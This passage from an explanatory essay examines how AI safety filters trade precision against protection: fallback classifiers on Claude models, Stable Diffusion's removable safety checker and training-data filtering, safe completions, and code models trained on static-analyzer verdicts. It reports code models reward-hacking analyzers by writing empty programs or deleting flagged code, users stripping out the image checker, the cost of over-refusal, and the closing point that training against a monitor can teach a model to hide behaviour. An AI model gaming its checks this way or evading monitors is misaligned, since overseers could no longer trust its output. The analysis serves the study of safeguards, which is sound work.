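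The complaints that followed came largely from programmers. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* collects user reports of fallbacks on ordinary work in C, C++ and Rust, including a request to find unused lines of code. Users suspected words such as "security", "vulnerable", "hook" and "unsafe". The last of these is part of the Rust language:

```
let first = unsafe { *numbers.as_ptr() };
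```

The line reads the first number in a list directly from memory. Programmers write `unsafe` to take responsibility for something the compiler can't check, in this case that the list isn't empty. They can't replace the keyword with another word, so a filter that reacted to it would be hard to avoid in low-level Rust code. But the users were guessing from their own experience, and the classifier may have responded to the subject of the code instead. Such code often accesses memory directly, as many attacks do.

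For biology, by contrast, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier on 7 August that had cut fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier on them. Fable could then explain symptoms, interpret laboratory results, teach biology and help medical staff with more of their clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so Anthropic didn't consider Fable usable for professional biology research or drug development.

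The improvement was large for the public, but it probably left precision very low. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the old fallbacks was harmful, and the new classifier still catches that one. It is now one of 150 fallbacks instead of 1,000, so precision has risen from 0.1% to 0.7%. The important question is whether the new classifier does still catch it. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up in August to make the model more convenient to use.

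### Verified professionals and newer models

Better classifiers can't fully solve the problem for professionals, because a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon may send the same request. Anthropic therefore began to consider who was asking. Its Cyber Verification Program relaxes some restrictions on its Opus models for people who do legitimate security work. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for internal research, with safeguards that allow more biology work.

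Verifying professionals can reduce false alarms without loosening the classifier for everyone else. If professionals trigger half of all false alarms, verification could remove up to half. But an impostor who gets through faces a weaker filter, so the company has to check applicants carefully, which is slow and intrusive. The engineer at ./techtipsy objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up exemptions from data retention, with no guarantee of being approved to protect his own service. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as compatible with zero data retention, so the data retention condition may not apply to every model. The life sciences programme takes applications from organisations, which is little help to a student or an independent researcher.

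Anthropic has extended the classifiers to cheaper models as those models became more capable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5.

| Model | Dual-use biology | Offensive cybersecurity | Cutting-edge AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 answers, as for most other biology | Opus 4.8 answers | Hidden weakening, soon replaced by a visible fallback |
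| Fable 5 and 5.1 after August | Opus 5 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | An Opus model answers a narrow set of requests |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers a narrow set of requests |

How much false alarms hurt users depends on how often they happen and how much worse the fallback model is than the one the user chose. When the classifiers flagged a biologist's request to Fable 5 in June, the biologist got Opus 4.8. By late August, the fallback was Opus 5, a better model. But a toxicologist who upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 began to get fallbacks that the older model didn't have.

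In cybersecurity, the classifiers on the newer Opus models are narrower. They let users scan source code for vulnerabilities and fix what they find, but requests to build attacks or test a system by breaking into it may fall back. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check on Opus 5, similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues tested, whose first stage reads the model's internal activity. Cyber requests fall back less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. For the strongest model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still lists cybersecurity and biology as areas where many queries go to less capable models.

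Users may also have to pay for harmless requests that are blocked. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers stop before any answer appears, so that attackers can't test the safeguards for free. It doesn't charge for requests that other classifiers stop at this stage. The company says these three categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

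### Why Google's 10% limit does not fit

Google's 10% limit relies on feedback from developers, who benefit when a warning is correct. Fable's classifiers stop one person to protect others, so nearly all the feedback would be negative however well the classifiers worked.

The potential victims of an attack can't give feedback, because they never learn that a block protected them. So somebody has to weigh their safety against the inconvenience to harmless users, much as Facebook accepts more false alarms where a miss would do serious harm. In the example of the wide margin, each extra harmful request stopped came with 10,000 false alarms. If a needless fallback costs a user $5 in lost time and quality, stopping one more harmful request costs users $50,000 in total.

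Suppose a successful attack would do $1 trillion of damage, and answering one harmful request makes it more likely by one in a million. Stopping the request is then worth $1 million, twenty times what the wide margin costs. If nine out of ten people making such requests would get the same help elsewhere, stopping one is still worth $100,000, twice the cost. But if the request makes an attack more likely by only one in a hundred million, stopping it is worth $10,000, a fifth of the cost. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities. The risk of catastrophe can justify precision that would be far too low for a static analyzer, but it can't justify every false alarm.

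The false alarms may also do more than waste time. A filter that keeps biologists from using Fable in their work may delay treatments, and one that interrupts a security fix leaves the weakness open for longer. Anthropic regards biology and medicine as the field where AI could do the most good. Neither the sick people who would have benefited from faster research nor the victims of an attack appear in the feedback.

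More useful measures for a filter like this would be the false alarm rate for each group of users, the share of harmful requests that get through when people try to evade it, and how much the answers to those requests help. Anthropic has published evidence on the second. Participants in a bug bounty found no way to unlock all the blocked behaviour in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. For the third, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have proposed scoring each bypass partly by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools already allow.

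### What blocked users did next

Anthropic's fallback rates measure how often the classifiers fired, not what people did afterwards. When automatic switching is on, the user gets an answer from Opus instead, and many people probably accept it and carry on. Anthropic could use its records to count how many users accept the weaker answer, how many edit the message and how many stop using Claude for that kind of work. It would also need to compare them with similar users who were not blocked, because people change models for many other reasons, including price.

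Individual accounts show that some users leave, but not how common this is. The engineer at ./techtipsy took his security problem to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It confirmed the weakness, helped fix it and checked that the fix worked. Schirano automated the switch with an instruction, named "DoNotSabotage", that sends any Claude work to one of two other models, Astra or Neon. He was reacting to answers he distrusted and not to a visible block, so his case is better evidence that lost trust drives users away than that false alarms do.

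Patro finished his translation of salmon, and the new version has already overtaken the old one. The classifier only delayed this harmless project, but he lost his good opinion of Fable as a result.

Users who leave take their harmless requests to models that may have weaker checks or none. This does little damage in itself, but a company that loses customers to less careful competitors has a reason to loosen its own filter, and the users who left may keep using those models for everything else.

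Whether the block protects anyone depends on what other models can do. GLM 5.3 could repair the engineer's product, so withholding that help from attackers achieved nothing. In biology, Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable anywhere else. If they are right, an attacker can't get the same help from another model, as the engineer did. Once a freely available model can give that help, blocking the request on Fable 5 will protect hardly anyone, but each false alarm will obstruct a harmless user as much as before.

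## Stable Diffusion: from a removable filter to filtered training data

Anthropic can enforce the classifiers on Fable 5 because users reach the model only through a service that runs the classifiers. Stability AI gave up that kind of control in August 2022, when it publicly released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer. The release included a filter that checked finished images, but users could remove it. Three months later, the company tried filtering the training data instead.

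### A checker that users could leave out

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the filter as a classifier "included by default in the overall software package". Its stated purpose was to remove images "that may not be desired by the model user", and users could readily adjust its settings. Such a filter helps someone who asks for a portrait and doesn't want a nude. But the worst misuse of Stable Diffusion was making sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, and the people who did this wanted the images the filter removed.

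The checker was a separate model that examined each image after the generator had finished it. Runway's online repository for version 1.5, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, stores the checker in its own folder, with a main file of 1.22 gigabytes. The generator works without that file. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) says that users could trivially disable the checker by editing the code that ran the model. The licence also set conditions on use, but a company can't enforce such terms on computers it can't monitor.

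When a company runs a model on its own server, every output has to pass through the filter, but people who download open weights can switch off the filter shipped with them, however accurate it is.

Nobody appears to have counted how many people left out Stable Diffusion's checker. The best indirect evidence comes from Civitai, a site where people share images and modified versions of open models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the share of Civitai images classed as NSFW ("not safe for work", mostly sexual) rose from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. A working checker would presumably have withheld many of these, so generating images without one was evidently common on the site. The figures don't show how common it was among Stable Diffusion's users in general, because Civitai attracts people who want to make such images and some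 of the images came from models that never had the checker.

### Version 2.0 loses people along with the pornography

Stability AI trained the first versions on images from LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web. The collection contained pornography and, as researchers later found, images of child sexual abuse. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company trained a model from scratch on a filtered part of the collection. A classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold for removing images as 0.1.

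Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that he had to block either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both would be disastrous (Fortune, 2022). The safety checker could not enforce that choice because users could remove it. Stability AI seems to have dropped the checker at this point, since the change history of its *stable-diffusion-2* repository includes an entry labelled "disable safety checker".

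Microsoft's model catalogue calls the threshold of 0.1 "conservative". The threshold excluded even images that scored 0.2, which the classifier rated as probably harmless. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was good at buildings, wildlife and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get similar results for people. The classifier had flagged many ordinary pictures of people, and removing them left the model worse at drawing human bodies.

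Some users accused the company of censorship. The Decoder quotes a moderator of the online community Unstable Diffusion, who argued that nothing stops an artist's brush from drawing whatever the artist wants. Mostaque replied that users could train the model further (fine-tune it) on the content it lacked.

Users also noticed that the new version no longer imitated particular artists on request, and some suspected that Stability AI had removed those artists' work from the training data. According to Mostaque, the cause was a change in how the model processed prompts, not the filter. The mistake was understandable because, as with the hidden safeguard on Fable 5, users couldn't tell from a poor result what had caused it.

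On 7 December, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a threshold of 0.98, so the filter removed only images the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe. The company continued training the existing models instead of starting from scratch. According to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the smaller of the two models was trained for another 220,000 steps at the new threshold, adding about 16% to the original 1.4 million. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, but it had also added data, so the looser filter may not explain all of the improvement.

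### Users kept version 1.5

Version 1.5 was still popular more than two years later. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that people were downloading it from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. Version 1.5 and SDXL, which Stability AI had released in July 2023, were the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5 also had 11,100 "likes" on Hugging Face, compared with 3,790 for Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* and 1,880 for version 2.0, though these counts come from different dates.

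Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions shared on Civitai. They report the number of NSFW versions and the ratio of NSFW versions to other versions. The third column is calculated from those two figures.

| Original model | NSFW variants | Other variants (calculated) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | about 76,000 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | about 930 | 0.20 |
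| SDXL | 19,015 | about 28,000 | 0.69 |

They interpret the low number for version 2 as evidence that filtering the training data reduced sexual use, but acknowledge that other changes may have contributed. The filter's direct effect seems smaller than that number implies, because version 2 also had about 80 times fewer harmless variants than version 1. If the proportion of NSFW variants had been the same as for version 1, version 2 would have had about 460 of them instead of 186. Most of the fall therefore came from people not building on version 2 at all.

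One Reddit user said people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't generate NSFW content. Others may have missed the artists' styles, the better human figures or prompts that no longer worked. All of them could keep using version 1.5, and so could anyone who wanted to misuse it. Most of the users who had left didn't return for version 2.1, which had a more relaxed filter.

Stability AI then seems to have returned to training on sexual images for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues infer this from the large amount of NSFW material people made with SDXL, because its technical report didn't describe any filtering.

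### What developers of open image and video models do now

Developers of newer open models say little about how they filter training data. Kamachee and colleagues, who think video models are following the same course as image models, examined the reports on ten popular video models. Only the report on Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned filtering NSFW training data, in one sentence. CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had done some filtering. None of the ten models' developers reported testing whether users could restore sexual content by fine-tuning.

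A developer who reports filtering may not have filtered strictly. Wan made up 62% of the search results for NSFW video models on Civitai and a related archive, while its share of the results for other video models was 41%.

Flux, an image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, has joined Stable Diffusion as a popular choice. Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of the two models made to depict identifiable people. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Someone can make such a variant with as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Filtering sexual images out of the training data doesn't stop people from adding a person's likeness. Once somebody has added missing content to an open model and shared the result, others can use it without the skill or data to add it themselves.

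### Deep Ignorance: a controlled test with text

Stability AI changed several parts of its model at once in version 2.0, so that release can't show what filtering alone does. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. It compares several language models that each have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, some of them on data with material related to biological threats removed.

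They first used a language model to build a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training text. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage of training and allowed almost half of them back in. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even in the most demanding arrangement.

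The researchers tested the models on questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. One test was multiple choice, with four answers per question. In the other, the models couldn't see the options side by side, which made it harder to guess by elimination.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, four options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
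| Threat-related biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the second test, the filtered models scored about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. On the first, they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because they could still pick out likely answers without knowing the facts. Their general abilities hardly changed. The milder filter's higher average comes mostly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it may be due to chance.

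O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) from papers on the removed subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful material.

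Training for 10,000 steps is inexpensive. A later paper by Maiwald and colleagues estimates that a run of this kind costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain. The collection of papers and test questions they used cost its makers more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might be even harder to assemble. That difficulty is less of an obstacle to an attacker who already has the papers or can download a model that somebody else has fine-tuned.

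The filter also failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, because they could still use facts that had been kept out of their training data. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

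O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private, which could train a model without the dangerous facts and give approved users a database that contains them. A verified vaccine researcher could then work with the subject, while an attacker who got past the output filter could extract less from the model.

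### Later results on precision and durability

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced the damage to related subjects by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. Token filtering left their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with a thirtieth for document filtering.

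The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss on the other subjects tested. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which eased a worry that models trained on filtered data might not learn to refuse questions on subjects they hardly know.

The results on durability are less encouraging. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. Training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers was then enough to make the model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one. *DETER* also tested adding, at regular intervals, a training step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many but still a small amount. The difference from the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*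 partly reflects different models and measures, since predicting the next word of a medical paper is probably easier to relearn than answering technical questions.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. But a user who had the missing sequences could restore the lost performance for at most about $80 in computing time.

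The damage was also uneven, and most of it concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the largest model's predictions of mutation effects barely got worse, even though the filter had removed every viral protein. Removing data on a subject therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be bad at it.

Developers may eventually not have to choose between a filtered and an unfiltered model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests a way of training a model in parts, so that a developer can control who gets access to a particular ability. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, the method worked about as well as filtering the data and needed about a fifth of the amortised computing power.

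### Gaps that are hard to see and costly to repair

When an output filter raises a false alarm, one user loses one answer, and the company can adjust the threshold the same day. But wrongly filtering a document out of the training data affects every user of the model, and users can't report the mistake by clicking "Not useful".

A filter can raise a great many such false alarms. In tests, the word list in Deep Ignorance caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, and 44% to 58% of its flags were correct. But more than a third of the test documents were on the unwanted subjects, a far higher share than on the web. The strict filter removed about 35 million of the 410 million documents in the main training set. If 1% of the 410 million had been on the unwanted subjects, about 30 million of the removed documents would have been harmless, and only about 12% of the removals would have been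 correct.

The general tests showed little damage, but they might miss a gap in a specialised subject. The word list included "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", and a model that had learned less about vaccines could still do well on tests of common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't reveal. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical documents also worsened performance on biology questions, by about a third as much as on medical questions.

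Training one of the Deep Ignorance models took about 15,600 hours of processor time. At $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, retraining it to correct a mistake in the filter would cost about $62,000, and the largest commercial models cost far more. Training the existing model further is cheaper, as version 2.1 of Stable Diffusion showed, but developers first have to discover what is missing. If the weights are open, anything that makes it 20 times harder for an attacker to restore the missing knowledge could also make it harder for a hospital to restore it for medical use. A company that keeps its weights private can avoid this conflict, because it decides who may retrain the model.

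Even a well-made training filter protects people only if users move to the filtered model. Stability AI could not recall version 1.5, and later attempts to remove harmful models had the same problem. In May 2025, Civitai banned variants made to imitate real people, but users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers should filter anyway, because making misuse harder reduces harm even when filtering can't prevent misuse. Like the blocks on Fable 5, filtering protects people most when it covers abilities that no freely available model has yet.

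Filtering training data is also better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered to reduce toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but can't easily reconstruct precise scientific facts it has never seen. To change behaviour, developers can instead keep the data and train the model on a checker's verdicts.

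## Using the checker's verdict in training: safe completions and code models

Developers can train a model on a checker's verdicts through reinforcement learning instead of filtering the data. The model writes an answer, the checker scores it, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If this works, the finished model rarely produces anything the checker would flag, even when the checker is no longer running. Users then have no warning to ignore or filter to switch off. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT's models this way on judgments about safety, and several research groups have trained code models on the verdicts of static analyzers.

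### Judging the answer instead of the request

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. That person may be preparing for a holiday or building a bomb, and the request doesn't reveal which.

The decision could depend on small differences in wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same electrical details of setting off a firework charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Users can easily bypass such refusals by rewording their requests, and the model also refuses harmless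 users who happen to choose a phrase that sounds suspicious.

OpenAI built a different method, safe completions, which assesses the model's answer, into the GPT-5 models, released in August 2025. Under the revised policy on illegal activity, an answer is unsafe if it would make harm materially easier. If someone asks how car thieves work, for example, the model may describe well-known methods in broad terms but may not give instructions. If the user states an intention to hurt somebody, the model should refuse to give even general information.

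Training has two stages. In the first, a model receives each request with the written policy, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model discards the unsafe answers, and the model in training learns from the rest without the policy in its input. It learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

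The second stage is reinforcement learning. One grader scores how well an answer complies with the policy, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as for doing what the user asked. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The scores in the following example are invented.

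| Answer to a request with harmless and harmful uses | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details, clearly against the policy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Full answer that slightly oversteps the policy | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| General explanation within the policy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a clear violation. If it had averaged them, the dangerous answer in the first row would have earned 0.5. But helpfulness can still outweigh a small violation, as the fourth row shows, so the result depends on how harshly the safety grader scores borderline answers.

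### What safe completions changed

Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, one trained with safe completions and the other trained to refuse. They generated four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The safe-completion model gave safe answers more often on requests with unclear intent. The two were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity.

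The gap was larger between OpenAI's released models. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also stronger in other ways, so the new training may not account for the whole gain.

The unsafe answers that remained were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

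The reported gains in helpfulness were largest on malicious requests, at more than one point on a four-point scale. But the scale scores a bare refusal lowest and gives more points for safety advice or alternatives, so a model that learns to add advice to its refusals will score higher even if the user doesn't want the advice.

Three to five human reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the older type's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the other's in 30%. Their ratings are better evidence than the automatic grades, because the automatic safety grader applied OpenAI's policies, as the reward had in training. But the reviewers weren't the people who had made the requests, and the study didn't measure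 whether users reworded their requests less often or stayed with ChatGPT.

Some harmless users may be worse off. When GPT-5 received the firework request that o3 had answered, it withheld the numbers and suggested consulting the manufacturer's data and professional standards. A licensed pyrotechnician would have lost a useful answer. Judging the output prevents users from getting dangerous details by sounding innocent, but it also withholds those details from people with legitimate uses for them.

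OpenAI has since reintroduced some judgment about who is asking. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The overview also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at "safely completing unsafe requests" and at avoiding unnecessary refusals, though it doesn't name the training method behind the improvement. Other researchers have separated answering from refusing more strictly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more informative without changing the decision to refuse.

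### Training a code model with an analyzer

A static analyzer can serve as the checker for a code model. It is fast and needs no human grader. Coverity's prospective customers stopped reading warnings after three false alarms, but false alarms won't stop a model from being trained on the analyzer's output.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, describe a system called REAL. Suppose the task is to write a program that lists hotel rooms below a price the visitor types in. The model might write the database query in either of these ways:

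```
cur.execute("SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE price < " + max_price)
cur.execute("SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE price < ?", (max_price,))
```

The first line pastes the visitor's text into the database command, so a visitor could type a command of their own and the database might run it, a fault called SQL injection. The second line sends the text separately, and the database treats it only as a value.

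In each round of training, the model writes a program and an analyzer follows the visitor's text through it. If the text can reach the database without a safeguard, the analyzer reports a fault. The program gets a quality score of 1 if the analyzer finds no faults and 0 otherwise. REAL then runs the program on test inputs, and the share of tests it passes is its functionality score. The reward is the average of the two scores, or −1 if the program doesn't run. The training algorithm then adjusts the model in small steps to make programs with high rewards more likely.

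A clean program that passes six of ten tests earns 0.8, and one that passes them all earns 1. In an example from the study, the model at first wrote an unsafe query and misread an "or" in the task as "and". It learned to write the query safely before it corrected the logic.

Yao and colleagues trained models of three sizes. The table shows results for the largest, with 7 billion parameters, on tasks held back from training.

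| Test tasks | Programs flagged | Programs that work | Work and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various security faults (164 tasks) | 61% → 17% | 30% → 76% | 11% → 62% |
| SQL injection (85 tasks) | 12% → 0% | 65% → 86% | 59% → 86% |
| Hard-to-maintain code (519 tasks) | 84% → 8% | 59% → 67% | 11% → 62% |

Flagged faults became much rarer, and more programs worked. The analyzer probably contributed little to the increase in working programs. The model had trained on similar tasks, and training it to imitate correct solutions produced even more working programs on the first set (87%), though the analyzer flagged about half of all the programs.

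When Yao and colleagues rewarded the model on the SQL tasks only for passing tests, without an analyzer, the share of flagged programs rose from 12% to 94%. The unsafe query passes ordinary tests as well as the safe one, so this reward did not penalize it.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot, lowers the reward for a program that passes its tests if the analyzer Bandit finds a serious problem. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a model trained to detect vulnerabilities instead of an analyzer.

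### Satisfying the checker without doing the job

A model rewarded only for avoiding faults can succeed by writing almost nothing. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues based the reward only on the analyzer, and the model produced empty programs or just comments. In a later test, they trained their smallest model with only the maintainability checker's verdict. The share of its programs that passed the checker rose from 22% to 99.8%, while the share that worked fell from 20% to 4%.

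*PurpCode* (2025) also reports that models learned that an answer with no code is always "secure". Its developers then gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code. A refusal without code earned 0.8, because the model still had to refuse malicious requests and a refusal was better than vulnerable code.

A less obvious way to pass the checker is to leave out only the code that triggers the warning. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) examined four methods for making code models more secure. None of them uses an analyzer as a training reward, but one, PromSec, revises each program until the analyzer Bandit finds no faults. With one of the models tested, 146 programs worked but contained a flagged fault. PromSec turned 63 of these into programs that had no flagged fault but no longer worked, and in 58 of the 63 it had removed the code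 containing the fault.

An analyzer can't detect this kind of failure, because a missing function contains no faults. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that between 37% and 60% of the programs from such methods didn't work, and that analyzers were especially likely to rate these programs secure. CodeQL, a widely used analyzer, rated 98.5% of PromSec's output secure, but only 15.5% of that output both worked and passed several analyzers.

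Functional tests are the usual remedy. They helped in Yao and colleagues' experiments, where the combined reward produced far more programs that were both clean and working than either reward alone. But when the scores are averaged, a program that runs, does nothing useful and passes no tests still earns 0.5, the same as a working program with a flagged fault. With OpenAI's formula, both would earn nothing. Neither formula protects a feature that the tests don't cover, because the model can drop it and keep the full reward.

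The project that uses a vulnerability-detecting model adds a reward for keeping a program's length and structure close to those of the version the code model wrote before training. This discourages empty programs without requiring tests for every task. It may also discourage good repairs, since some faults can be fixed only by reorganising the code.

### When the model learns the checker's mistakes

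Developers often ignore false alarms, which leaves working code intact, but a model may act on them. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran an analyzer after every line a model wrote. If the analyzer raised a warning, their system removed the line, added the warning to the model's instructions and let the model continue. The warnings guided the model as it wrote and were not used to train it, but the study shows how models respond to incorrect warnings.

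Some of the tasks required a web server set to accept connections from other computers. The analyzer Semgrep flags this setting because it can expose a program unintentionally, but here the warning was a false alarm. The models had instructions to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. The resulting server would start normally, but no other computer could connect to it.

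A training reward could reinforce this mistake. REAL's formula gives 0.5 both to a server that keeps the required setting, which passes all its tests but gets a warning, and to one that removes the setting, which gets no warning but fails its tests. Multiplying the scores would give both servers zero. Either way, the working server gets no more reward than the broken one. If the tests ran on the same machine as the server, the broken version would pass them too and get the full reward.

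A developer who disagrees with an analyzer can add a comment to suppress the warning, but a model's user can't suppress a habit the model learned in training that way. The user can ask for the missing setting, but first they have to notice that it is missing. Google lets a check stop a build only if it never stops correct code, and a check that shapes every program a model writes arguably needs similar care. Yao and colleagues instead designed their analyzer to catch as many faults as possible, and accepted less precision than other tools aim for.

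Not every false alarm leads to a bad change. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, one of the models that Lunghi and colleagues tested, kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of cases where the analyzer objected to fetching web addresses that the program works out as it runs. Many of the tasks required fetching addresses this way. Lunghi and colleagues suggest letting a model contest a warning by explaining why the task requires the flagged code. In training, someone would have to check the explanations, or the model could learn to write convincing excuses.

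A reward based on the checker's verdict can't discourage faults that the checker misses. On one set of tasks, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged no more than 5.6% of these insecure programs. Training a model only on their verdicts would not have discouraged the faults in the other 94% or more.

### Losing an independent test

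Even if the model never games the checker, training on the checker's verdicts makes it less useful for testing the trained model. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 500 of them vulnerable, and an analyzer detects 400 of the 500. Training then teaches the model to genuinely fix every fault the analyzer can detect. The model now writes only 100 vulnerable programs per 1,000, but the analyzer detects none of them, because the only faults left are the ones it misses. Its recall has fallen from 80% to zero, although the analyzer hasn't changed.

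If half of the 400 repairs only rewrite the fault in a form the analyzer doesn't recognise, 300 vulnerable programs remain. The analyzer again reports none, so its result is the same for a good outcome and a mediocre one. More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

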